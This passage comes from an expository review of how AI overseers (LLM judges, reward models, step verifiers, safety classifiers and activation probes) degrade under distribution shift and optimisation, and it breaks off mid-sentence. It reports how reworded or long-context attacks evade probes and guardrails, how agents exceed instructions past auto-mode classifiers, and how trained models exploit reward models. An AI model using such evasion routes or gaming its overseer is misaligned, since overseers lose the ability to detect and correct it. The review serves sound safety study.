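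Judges also did poorly when asked to assess a single quality, such as factual accuracy or toxicity. Across three tests of factual accuracy, Auto-J was right 53–63% of the time and GPT-4 72–85%. On a toxicity test, Auto-J was only 7 points less accurate than GPT-4, but it scored 52 to GPT-4's 83 on F1, which is harder to inflate when one kind of case is rare.

### How quickly a judge goes out of date

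GPT-4 was much larger than any of these judges, so the comparison mixes the effects of size and training. Singh and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing judges built on the same base models. They collected answers to olympiad-style mathematics problems from nine open models, which fell into two groups. The weak models, mostly older, solved 17–26% of the problems at the first attempt, and the strong models solved 42–50%. The weak group represented the models available when a developer trains a judge, and the strong group represented models released later.

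Each test item paired a correct answer with an incorrect one from the same model, so a judge couldn't succeed by recognising a better model's style. The weak and strong test sets used the same questions. The researchers trained three base models (Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B) in three ways:

- supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the judge imitates explanations from GPT-4o that led to the right verdict
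- DPO, which contrasts those explanations with ones that led to the wrong verdict
- a combination of the two.

A verdict counted as correct only if the judge chose the right answer in both orders, so independent guesses would succeed 25% of the time.

Their main measure of how well a judge copes with later models is:

FutureProof = Acc_strong(J_weak) − Acc_weak(J_weak)

J_weak is a judge trained on weak models' answers, and the subscript on Acc gives the source of the answers it judges. A negative value means the judge is less accurate on the stronger models' answers. On new questions, all nine combinations of base model and training method had negative values, with losses of 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points and an average of 3.6.

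However, the three base models lost 2.7, 3.0 and 4.7 points on the same change before any training as judges. This suggests that stronger models' mistakes are harder for any judge to detect, and that the measure mainly reflects this difficulty. The comparison is rough because untrained Llama started at only 31% and had little accuracy to lose.

A second measure compares two judges on the same strong answers, so the difficulty of the answers affects both:

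RefreshAdvantage = Acc_strong(J_strong) − Acc_strong(J_weak)

J_strong is a judge trained on strong models' answers. By this measure, using the older training data lowered scores by 0.3 to 7.6 points, with an average of 4.1. Judges trained with SFT alone gained least from newer data. Singh and colleagues also conclude that larger judges gain more under DPO, but their table of raw scores shows almost identical gains of 4.3 points for Ministral-8B and 4.4 for Mistral-24B.

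The loss was smaller in the other direction. On weak answers, judges trained on newer, strong answers scored between 3.3 points lower and 2.1 points higher than judges trained on weak ones, with an average loss of 1.1 points. A developer who needs one judge for both old and new models would therefore do better to train it on the new models' answers.

Retraining from scratch takes a lot of compute, so the researchers also tried updating the DPO-trained judges with one more pass through the strong answers. The table shows accuracy on strong answers to new questions.

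| Base model | Old judge | Updated judge | Judge retrained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.9% | 37.2% | 40.9% |
| Ministral-8B | 54.9% | 54.8% | 59.2% |
| Mistral-24B | 65.4% | 66.1% | 69.7% |

In the raw scores for Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B, the updated judges were still about 4 points behind the fully retrained ones, although Singh and colleagues describe the advantage of full retraining as close to zero. Updating reduced Mistral-24B's FutureProof loss from 3.2 points to under 1. But most of that improvement came from a fall in accuracy on the older answers, from 68.6% to 66.8%, which shows that a judge can improve on this kind of measure by getting worse at its original task.

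Judges lost more accuracy on new questions than on new answers, even though the new questions came from the same collection of problems as the training questions. In 17 of 18 comparisons, accuracy was lower on unseen questions than on training questions paired with new answers. The largest drop was for Mistral-24B trained on strong answers with the combined method, which fell 10.2 points, from 81.3% to 71.1%.

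Untrained Mistral-24B scored about 38% on both sets, so the unseen questions were not noticeably harder. The trained judge had apparently learned something about particular questions, perhaps their correct answers. Its 71.1% is still far above the untrained model's score, so the fall is better understood as the loss of an advantage on familiar questions than as damage from training. A developer who tests a judge on its training questions, even with fresh answers, will overestimate how well it works.

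The losses were smaller on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions covering 14 subject areas, where the researchers trained judges on two of the base models. Judges lost 0.1–1.8 points when moved from weak to strong answers, and 1.1–4.5 points when moved to unseen questions. Judges trained on the older, weak answers still gained 1.3–4.4 points from retraining on strong ones.

### Reward models on new prompts and answers

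The translation experiment by LeVine and colleagues partly reverses this pattern, with unfamiliar answers reducing a reward model's accuracy more than unfamiliar source texts did. Translating both the source texts and the answers lowered accuracy from 72.3% to 64.4%, almost as much as the two separate losses combined. The experiments differ too much to show which kind of shift is generally worse, because a change of language is not comparable to a new mathematics problem.

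The way a reward model learns its task also matters. A language model trained with DPO can supply an implied score, without the extra layer that an ordinary, explicit reward model uses:

r(x, y) = β log[π_DPO(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

Here π_DPO(y|x) is the probability that the trained model gives response y to prompt x, π_ref(y|x) is the same probability under a reference model, and β sets the scale. A response gets a high score if the trained model is much more likely to give it than the reference model is.

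Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared explicit and implicit reward models. They trained each on one of three preference datasets, then tested it on held-out data from the same dataset and on five other datasets. On the held-out data the two were about equal, with the explicit model winning 52% of the comparisons. Both lost accuracy on the other datasets, but the explicit model won more than 90% of the comparisons there. The implicit model's accuracy dropped by 3% on average and 7% at most. The implicit model also did worse in separate tests that changed only the prompts or only the responses.

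A difference this small can still affect a model that learns from the scores. Lin and colleagues used each reward model to label new responses for two more rounds of training a small language model. Its win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit reward model, but only to 11.1% with the implied one.

### Good transfer and its exceptions

The tests by Clymer and colleagues provide the best evidence that an overseer can keep its accuracy after a drastic change of subject. To allow for differences in difficulty, they used a measure called elicitation:

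elicitation = S / T

S is the reward model's accuracy on the new task after training on another task, and T is the best accuracy obtained by training on the new task. A value of 100% means that training on the other task did no harm.

A 30-billion-parameter model trained on Python problems reached 87% elicitation on US history and 96% on Python with altered syntax. Elicitation was 75% when the shift was from easy visual puzzles to much harder ones. These are large shifts, and a developer who had tested only such cases might reasonably have concluded that reward models generalise well.

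The same training gave much worse results on tests for specific mistakes. The model trained on Python scored 42.4% on a set where the instructions asked for wrong answers, although it could reach 95.2% when trained on that set. A model trained on visual puzzles scored 13.2% on questions that tempt people into a logical error but 94.4% on one test of sycophancy, and neither result would have been easy to predict from the puzzles.

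From the 69 shifts, the researchers selected a diverse set of 15 on which ordinary fine-tuning transferred poorly, and compared several training methods on them. The best method looked for a direction in the model's activations that separated good answers from bad ones, but it was still close to chance or worse on 6 of the 15. The researchers chose hard cases of both kinds, so the 40% failure rate doesn't apply to shifts in general.

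Accuracy on the training task was a poor predictor of which method would transfer best. When the methods were trained and tested on the same task, standard fine-tuning averaged 94% accuracy and the activation method 86%. But when they were trained on a different task, the activation method improved on an untrained baseline by 12% of attainable accuracy on average, compared with 4% for standard fine-tuning.

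Replacing 6 of about 650 training examples with examples from the target task was enough to correct the model's behaviour on some shifts to a new domain. But a model trained on pairs in which the better answer was always shorter kept preferring short answers even when 10% of its training examples showed the opposite. Developers therefore can't assume that a few corrections will fix a shortcut, and have to test for it again after retraining.

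### Step verifiers outside mathematics

Step verifiers are mostly trained on mathematics, and they help less in subjects further from it. When Zeng and colleagues used one of them, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, to weight votes, the gain was 4.80 points in mathematics, 2.94 in physics and 2.00 in chemistry, which also involve calculation. It was 0.34 points in philosophy and 0.20 in history, and 0.71 across all the other subjects together. The results for single subjects are noisy because each had 150 questions or slightly fewer, so the gain in philosophy amounts to about half a question.

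The verifiers did little harm even where they were nearly useless. The largest loss for either of the two main verifiers in any reported subject was 0.13 points. This is partly because the scores were used to weight a vote among 16 solutions, which would usually pick the most common answer even if the scores were random. Poor scores could do more damage if a developer simply kept the highest-scoring solution, because the other solutions could not outvote it.

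Zeng and colleagues then trained a mathematics verifier further on solutions from all 14 subject areas of MMLU-Pro. In law, the resulting verifier, VersaPRM, improved on a simple majority vote by 7.9%, compared with 1.3% for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM. The training and test questions were different but came from the same collection. The experiment therefore shows that developers can widen a verifier's domain, but not that they can make it reliable outside that domain.

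The wider training also depended on answer keys. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model labelled the steps, and its instructions included the correct final answer and definitions of good and bad steps. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, they agreed with 83% of its verdicts that a solution was sound and 70% of its verdicts that one was flawed. Without the answer and the definitions, agreement with the "sound" verdicts fell to 7%. Multiple-choice law questions have answer keys, but most requests for legal advice do not, so this method would be harder to apply to them.

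A trained verifier may perform poorly even within a broad domain. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter verifier trained with step-by-step labels on the same multi-subject data. On held-out solutions, it found the first error in 77.1% of the flawed ones but recognised only 36.4% of the error-free ones as correct. Its F1, here the harmonic mean of those two rates, was 49.5.

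Training on artificial problems has produced limited transfer. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) trained a verifier on automatically generated symbolic reasoning and tested it on mathematics. The verifier's average F1 rose from 4.1 before training to 10.0 with 5,000 examples and 19.2 with 20,000. It had learned something general about valid steps, but with an F1 of 19.2 it would still miss most errors or reject most sound solutions.

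### Harder problems in the same subject

A step verifier can also lose accuracy within mathematics when the problems get harder. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 solutions to problems ranging from primary-school arithmetic to olympiad level. Human experts marked the earliest error in each solution, if there was one, and a verifier had to find the same error or recognise that there was none. The verifiers available at the time typically failed on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, the benchmark's two easier problem sets.

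In the newer *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026), a baseline verifier's F1 fell from 35.2 on GSM8K and 38.8 on MATH to 17.9 and 18.9 on the two olympiad-level collections. The paper's own method did better on average than this baseline. Part of the decline must come from the problems themselves, since the human experts also had more trouble with them. The first three experts agreed on 95.9% of the sound GSM8K solutions, but on only 47.8% of the flawed ones from Omni-MATH, the hardest collection. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of all solutions, mainly because the experts could not agree, so the test probably leaves out many of the cases hardest for a verifier.

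Difficulty doesn't fully explain the existing verifiers' weak results, because general models prompted to criticise each step did better on the same solutions. A verifier that Zheng and colleagues trained on PRM800K, a collection of human judgements about solutions to MATH problems, also did better. Its training problems were no harder than MATH, which suggests that the existing verifiers did worse because of their training labels.

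Several of the weaker verifiers were trained on automatic labels, which rate a step by how often solutions continuing from it reach the correct final answer. This works acceptably on easy problems, where a correct answer usually means sound reasoning. Experts found errors in 3.5% of GSM8K solutions with correct final answers, 18.8% of those for MATH and 51.8% of those for Omni-MATH. A verifier that relies on the final answer will therefore often approve flawed reasoning on the hardest problems.

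Choosing training examples more carefully can offset some of these losses. In *Uncertainty-Based Methods for Automated Process Reward Data Construction and Output Aggregation* (2025), a verifier trained on 40,000 examples chosen by a measure of uncertainty outperformed others trained on 200,000–500,000 automatically labelled examples.

### Verifiers that reason and models that need no training

A judge that works through a problem before giving a verdict might lose less accuracy on unfamiliar material, because it can check an argument it has never seen before. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers some indirect support. Its method rewards a reasoning model only for correctly predicting whether a final answer is right, yet the model also gets better at judging individual steps. Fine-tuned judges such as Prometheus did badly at this kind of transfer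 from one form of verdict to another. The result doesn't show that the model would judge well in a new subject.

Other results are less encouraging. The judges trained by Singh and colleagues lost accuracy on new questions even though they learned from written explanations as well as verdicts. The proof grader trained on the Open Proof Corpus was also a reasoning model, but still lost most of the benefit of its training on undergraduate problems.

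Another option is to avoid specialised training. Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models*, used a general model that answers yes-or-no questions with probabilities. They asked it one question about each step an AI agent took, and used the answers as part of the agent's training signal. The same model worked for household tasks and online shopping with only the question reworded. The trained agents took fewer idle actions, explored more and repeated themselves less. This is evidence that the training signal was useful, but it doesn't show how often the individual verdicts were right.

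### Collapse and mild decline

Accuracy fell furthest, to well below chance, when a test reversed a relationship that had held in training, such as the link between a polished answer and a correct one. This can happen even when the subject stays the same. A new verdict format can be almost as damaging, but an operator knows the required format in advance and can usually avoid the problem.

A new subject has much less consistent effects. The reward model trained on Python remained useful for US history, while the mathematics verifiers were nearly useless there. One likely reason is that the reward model had to separate good answers from ones that failed to follow the instruction, and those failures may come with general signs of poor quality. A step verifier, by contrast, has to know whether a particular historical claim supports the next one. Step verifiers also do much worse on harder problems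 in a familiar subject, though some of that decline would affect any overseer.

The smallest decline, about 4 points on average, occurred when Singh and colleagues' judges, trained on older data, assessed newer models' answers to the same kind of question. But the strong models in that experiment were still wrong on at least half of the mathematics problems, and the experiment covered only one step from weaker to stronger models. A judge used through several such steps could decline considerably more.

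## Safety classifiers and activation probes in use and on unfamiliar inputs

Unlike a judge that grades answers for training, a safety classifier on a live service has to check every request or action while a user waits. Nearly everything it checks is harmless. Developers therefore often use a small dedicated classifier to monitor a large model, even though a second large model would have more knowledge of the subject.

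### Why developers use small classifiers

Cost is the most obvious reason to use a specialised overseer. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind detects requests for help with cyberattacks. It notes that checking every exchange with a second model of comparable ability could double the cost of the service.

Small classifiers are also faster. In *Reflex-Guard*, Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026) built a filter around a text encoder with 33 million parameters. The filter took 37.6 milliseconds per request, while Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier made from a full language model, took 255.

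An operator can also adjust a classifier's threshold without retraining it. Lowering the threshold catches more harm but blocks more legitimate users. Kramár and colleagues chose their threshold by minimising a weighted average of error rates. The weights were 50 for the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic, 5 for the miss rate on attacks, and 2 for the false-alarm rate on harmless questions about cybersecurity. The large weight on ordinary traffic makes sense because ordinary requests vastly outnumber attacks, so a one-point rise in their false-alarm rate affects far more people than a one-point rise in the miss rate.

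A dedicated classifier also applies a fixed policy. The developer writes down what is allowed, collects or generates examples of allowed and disallowed content, and trains the classifier on them. The developer can then improve the classifier without retraining the main model, but changing the policy usually means making new examples and training the classifier again.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* presents an alternative: two open models that read a written policy each time they classify something, so a developer can change the rules by editing the text. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* reports F1 scores of 82.9% and 79.9% for the smaller model on two public moderation tests, compared with 79.8% and 81.0% for GPT-5 with reasoning. But OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better, and that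 its policy-reading models can be slow and expensive to run. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*, OpenAI has used up to 16% of its total compute for safety reasoning in some recent launches.

A trained classifier is therefore the better choice when the policy is stable and there are plenty of examples, while a model that reads the policy is better when the rules change often. That model can still misjudge kinds of requests that were rare in its training data.

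### What developers report

Anthropic trains its classifiers on synthetic examples generated from a written "constitution" of allowed and forbidden content, mainly to stop its models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version reduced the success rate of attacks from 86% to 4.4%, but increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7% and the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the refusal figure came from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents only about 19 extra refusals.

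Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a cheaper system with two stages. An activation probe scores every exchange and escalates about 5.5% of them to a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The final score combines the two:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

In a month-long trial on live traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of requests for refusal, and Anthropic estimates that it adds about 1% to compute. It uses about 40 times less compute than an earlier design that ran one large classifier on every exchange.

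Anthropic describes the change in refusals as an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The drop is smaller within the paper, where Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design refused 0.073% of production traffic. Two intermediate designs refused 0.038% and 0.036%, slightly less than the final system. The new system's clearest advantage is therefore that it needs less compute.

In about 198,000 attempts, paid testers found one high-risk vulnerability, meaning an attack that obtained sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. This is good evidence that a broadly useful attack is hard to find, but it doesn't measure the share of harmful requests that the classifier misses.

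Classifiers that check AI agents' actions have a different job, since the danger often comes from an agent exceeding its instructions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that decides whether a coding agent may act without asking the user. The classifier is a general-purpose model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, given this specialised role by a fixed prompt. It reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent cannot persuade it to approve an action.

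The classifier first gives an immediate verdict and errs on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, the same model examines the action again with an instruction to reason carefully.

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on 52 real actions that exceeded instructions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 1.8% | 5.7% |

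The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubles the miss rate. The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it represents about nine misses in 52 actions, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected these actions from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the test leaves out any that nobody noticed.

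Later results are somewhat better. In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the classifier blocked 89% of 1,053 planted dangerous commands, while paid testers who saw the same commands refused 13.6%. The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own code at risk, which may have made them less careful. After changes prompted by outside testing, the miss rate on synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%, though those attacks included the ones Anthropic had used to improve the classifier.

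### The effect of rare harm

When harm is rare, even an accurate classifier raises mostly false alarms. If π is the share of actions that are harmful, s the share of harmful actions the classifier catches and f the share of harmless actions it wrongly flags, then:

share of alarms that are real = πs / [πs + (1 − π)f]

Suppose an AI agent takes 1,000,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful. The table compares a classifier's performance before and after a distribution shift. On familiar actions, it catches 95% of harmful actions with a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. After the shift, it catches 60% with a false-alarm rate of 2%.

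| | Familiar actions | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions caught | 95 | 60 |
| Harmful actions missed | 5 | 40 |
| False alarms | about 5,000 | about 20,000 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 1.9% | 0.3% |

After the shift, reviewers find one real case in about 334 alarms, compared with one in about 54 before it. If they still have time for only 5,100 alarms and pick them at random, they will review about 15 of the 60 harmful actions that the classifier flagged.

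An operator would at least notice that alarms had quadrupled. A shift that affects only the harmful actions is much harder to detect. If the catch rate falls from 95% to 60% while false alarms stay at 0.5%, the number of missed harmful actions rises eightfold, but the total number of alarms falls only from about 5,095 to 5,060, which is well within ordinary random variation.

The same formula shows why developers work so hard to reduce false alarms. On this hypothetical traffic, the first stage of Anthropic's action classifier would catch 93 harmful actions and raise about 85,000 false alarms. Both stages together would catch 83 and raise about 4,000. Adding the second stage would therefore miss ten more harmful actions but make each alarm nearly 20 times more likely to be real. Even then, only about 2% of alarms would be real. A classifier that catches 95% of harmful actions would have to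 flag fewer than one in 10,000 harmless actions for half its alarms to be real.

### New rules and new prompts

A safety classifier can miss harmful content because it fails to recognise it or because its policy doesn't cover it. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 safety classifiers and moderation services against rules from more than 150 policy documents in eight domains, including finance, law and cybersecurity. Language models generated examples that broke a rule and, for each one, a harmless counterpart on the same topic. A classifier that reacts only to the topic would flag both.

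Results varied sharply by domain. Meta's LlamaGuard 4 caught 75.9% of the violations in cybersecurity but only 3.8% of those based on the EU AI Act. An older version, LlamaGuard 2, caught 86.2% and 53.4% respectively, so an operator who upgraded would have caught fewer violations in both domains. Microsoft's Azure Content Safety caught none of the finance violations.

Some of these low scores reflect differences between the rules a filter was built to enforce and the rules it was tested against. A filter for violent or sexual content isn't designed to flag insider trading, and its developer may never have claimed that it would. Coverage can also be uneven when the moderator is a general model rather than a trained classifier. A moderation tool that used GPT-4o caught 90.2% of the cybersecurity violations but only 33.1% of those involving code generation.

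In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten open safety classifiers on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new prompts written for the study, in which any harmful intent was usually less explicit. Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate on the public prompts, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on those to 33.8% on the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop, from 56.2% to 49.7%.

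However, the new set has a much higher proportion of harmful prompts (135 of 145) than the public set (about 800 of 1,300). If a classifier caught half of the harmful prompts and correctly passed 90% of the harmless ones in both sets, it would score about 65% on the public set and 53% on the new one. The change in proportions alone would cause this 12-point drop.

Young's overall figures allow a rough correction. On harmful prompts alone, Qwen3Guard's catch rate still fell sharply, from about 90% on the public prompts to between 29% and 36% on the new ones. Granite's was about 50% on the public prompts and between 46% and 53% on the new ones, so it may not have fallen at all. But Granite was a poor classifier to begin with, so its small gap is a weak reason to choose it.

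Granite's low score seems to reflect unreadable answers as well as wrong ones. It explicitly allowed only 12.5% of harmful prompts, so most of its other errors on them were apparently answers that the scoring program couldn't read as a verdict. In 11.1% of cases, Granite answered the prompt like a chat assistant instead of labelling it, sometimes producing harmful content. Nemotron-Safety-8B did the same in 13.6% of cases.

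There were only 145 new prompts, which gives a margin of error of about 8 points, and Young designed them around approaches he expected to work. Some labels are also debatable. One prompt asks which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, which many people would consider harmless. Young suggests that Qwen3Guard may have seen the public prompts in training, but acknowledges that ordinary distribution shift could also explain the results.

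Young also tested five of the classifiers with seven instruction templates. Qwen3Guard's accuracy varied by only 1.0 point, which he interprets as a sign that it understands harmful content. But its accuracy also fell the most on new prompts, so stable accuracy across templates is evidently poor evidence that a classifier can handle new content.

Changing the mix of cases can matter just as much for agent actions. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a secondary summary of a stress test, covers 253 actions where the permitted and forbidden targets were close together. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the forbidden actions and blocked 19.8% of the permitted ones. The test deliberately concentrated on borderline cases, which helps explain why its miss rate was so much higher than Anthropic's 17%. Some actions, such as edits to files inside the user's project, also never reach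 the classifier. Among the kinds of action it does examine, the miss rate was 70.3%.

Anthropic found a similar weakness in its own tests. In most of the misses it examined, the classifier had detected that an action was dangerous but wrongly classified it as one the user had agreed to.

### How an activation probe works

To train an activation probe, developers run labelled prompts through the supervised system and record its activations at one or more layers. Each token then has a list of numbers, x, and the simplest probe learns a matching list of weights, w. For a prompt of n tokens:

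score = (1/n) × (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) + b

Here w·x is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight, and b is a constant. A standard function then converts the score to a probability. This classifier is called a linear probe, and it works if harmful and harmless prompts tend to produce activations that differ in a consistent direction.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a linear probe reading every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

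A probe that monitors an answer as the system writes it has a harder training problem, because the labels apply to whole exchanges. Two exchanges might begin identically, with only one of them later becoming harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm during the shared beginning, although that part is harmless in both. Cunningham and colleagues therefore averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens at a time and weighted the training error at each position t by:

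weight(t) = exp(z̄ₜ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ)

Here z̄ₜ is the averaged score at position t, and the sum covers all positions in the exchange. Positions with low scores get little weight, so the probe can give a harmless beginning a low score without a large penalty. A high score in a harmless exchange gets a large weight and a large penalty.

On about 7,000 exchanges from human testers, the resulting probe did almost as well as the classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5, though it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The two together did better than either alone. Their scores were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers, which suggests that the probe picks up different signs of harm even though all were trained on similar data. The exchanges were no longer than 20,000 tokens, so this test didn't show how the probe would handle much longer ones.

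A probe's weights apply to one system's activations, so upgrading that system can change the probe's input even when the text stays the same. A separate text classifier doesn't have this problem.

### Changed wording and longer contexts

If a probe has learned to recognise harmful meaning, rewording a request should make little difference to the probe's score. *False Sense of Security* (2025), which argues that probes for malicious input fail to generalise, describes a test in which a language model rewrites instructional text with different phrases and sentence structures but the same meaning. A probe that has learned typical phrases will score the new version differently.

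Kramár and colleagues measured the effects of wording and length. They trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations from short prompts and some conversations, and compared them with Gemini models prompted to classify the same requests. Another model wrote the reworded attacks, and an automatic check confirmed that they still produced harmful answers. The researchers made the long inputs by combining short requests with code from related software projects. The harmless long inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

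| Overseer | Short attacks missed | Reworded attacks missed | Long-context attacks missed | Long harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 13.7% | 47.6% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 43.4% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 35.5% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Rolling-window probe | 8.6% | 42.5% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.6% | 20.7% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
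| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 11.4% | 41.8% | 55.4% | 0.2% |

Rewording made the attacks harder for every overseer to detect. The miss rate of the prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash rose by about 12 percentage points, while that of the rolling-window probe rose by 34 points from the same starting rate. The added difficulty might therefore explain about a third of the probe's increase. The smaller Flash Lite's miss rate rose nearly as much as the probes' did, so using a general model was not enough to prevent the problem.

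A linear probe fails on long inputs because it averages over all tokens, so a short harmful passage barely affects the result. Suppose 200 tokens of a harmful request each score +5, and 899,800 tokens of ordinary code each score −1. The average is about −0.999, almost the same as the −1 for the code alone. An attention probe gives some tokens more weight than others, but the small weights on hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens can still add up to more than the weight on the harmful passage.

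Taking the highest score anywhere in the input avoids this dilution but causes false alarms. If each position has a one-in-a-million chance of a misleadingly high score, independently of the others, an input with 900,000 positions has about a 59% chance of containing at least one such score. One probe that Kramár and colleagues built this way missed none of the long-context attacks, but it flagged 44% of the long harmless inputs.

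Their rolling-window probe takes a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and uses the highest one, a compromise that lets a harmful passage stand out while reducing the effect of a single odd token. Without any training on long inputs, it missed only 3.0% of the attacks in them. Training an attention probe directly on long inputs reduced its misses to 1.3%, but took 22 times the resources. Neither change helped much with rewording.

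These results justify more confidence in probes than the linear probe's 99.1% miss rate alone would. The length problem came largely from how the probes combined their scores, and Google has since used the findings to deploy probes in Gemini. The rolling-window probe raised false alarms on 6.7% of harmless cybersecurity questions, compared with 14.1% for the prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers still consider rewording and other deliberate attacks unsolved.

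A probe can also pass uncertain cases to a larger model. When Kramár and colleagues used the probe's classification for very high and very low scores and sent the remaining 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination had a lower error than either alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide. But a harmful long input would never reach the larger model if a linear probe scored it almost the same as harmless code. Lowering the threshold far enough to include it would also send on most harmless long inputs, which would remove much of the saving that made the probe worthwhile.

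## When the supervised system is optimised against the overseer or outgrows it

A classifier on a live service receives whatever its users send, whereas an overseer that supplies a training signal receives answers from a model being trained to get high scores from it, whether or not those scores are deserved. Training can therefore shift the model's answers towards the cases the overseer gets wrong, even if the questions never change and nobody intends any deception.

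An idealised form of training shows how this happens. It multiplies the share of each kind of answer by exp(t × score), where t is the strength of the training, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses this reweighting as a stand-in for reinforcement learning. Suppose 20% of a model's answers are good and score 1, almost all the rest are mediocre and score 0, and one in 1,000 is bad but the overseer gives it a 2.

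| Strength of training, t | Good answers | Mediocre answers | Bad answers | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 79.9% | 0.1% | 0.20 |
| 3 | 77% | 15% | 8% | 0.92 |
| 6 | 33% | 0.3% | 67% | 1.66 |

Moderate training against the overseer nearly quadruples the share of good answers, but stronger training produces a model that gives mostly bad ones, even as the overseer's average score keeps rising. The overseer would have been 99.9% accurate in a test on the model's answers from before this training.

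### The overoptimisation laws

Overoptimisation means raising an overseer's score past the point where true quality stops improving. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it in language models of the GPT-3 generation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as true quality. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences, and then optimised a language model against each one.

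To measure how far optimisation had changed the language model, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average of log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] over the optimised model's answers, where π(y|x) is the probability that the optimised model gives answer y to prompt x, and π₀(y|x) is the same probability for the original model. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in true reward closely followed these laws:

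- Best-of-n selection: R(d) = d(a − b × d)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b × log d)

Best-of-n selection means generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest score from the smaller reward model. The coefficient a describes the initial rise in true reward, and b describes how strongly overoptimisation pulls it back down. Both vary with the reward model and the method. For best-of-n selection, the KL divergence depends only on n:

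KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

For example, if a = 1 and b = 0.25, true reward peaks at d = a/(2b) = 2, where the gain is 1. The KL divergence is then 4, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 147 answers. The gain falls back to zero at d = 4, but reaching that point would take about 24 million answers per question, which few developers would generate. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because it can keep changing the model for as long as training continues. In the formula for reinforcement learning, true reward peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and then declines.

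Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n law using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it went on to predict the results for up to 60,000. Random noise in the scores can't explain the decline. If a score is the sum of true quality and independent noise, and both follow normal distributions with a mean of zero, then:

expected quality = score × Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(noise)]

With equal variances, each extra point of score brings half a point of quality on average, so optimisation is wasteful but never harmful. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline mainly to distribution shift. As optimisation moves the answers away from the reward model's training data, features that used to accompany quality no longer do.

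Larger reward models had lower values of b. In the example, reducing b from 0.25 to 0.20 would raise the peak gain from 1 to 1.25, and the best number of answers from about 147 to about 1,400. A small specialist might therefore grade ordinary answers well but fail sooner when used as a training signal. The language model's size mattered less, since versions with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence. However, Gao and colleagues considered these models too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that the laws might not hold for models that could.

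Overoptimisation also occurs in methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the scaling law for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's verdicts as the measure of quality.

More training data helps, but slowly. Gao and colleagues found no clean law for this, and Aouad and colleagues have since proposed one. For a reward model trained on M comparisons and a limit of K on the KL divergence, they prove that:

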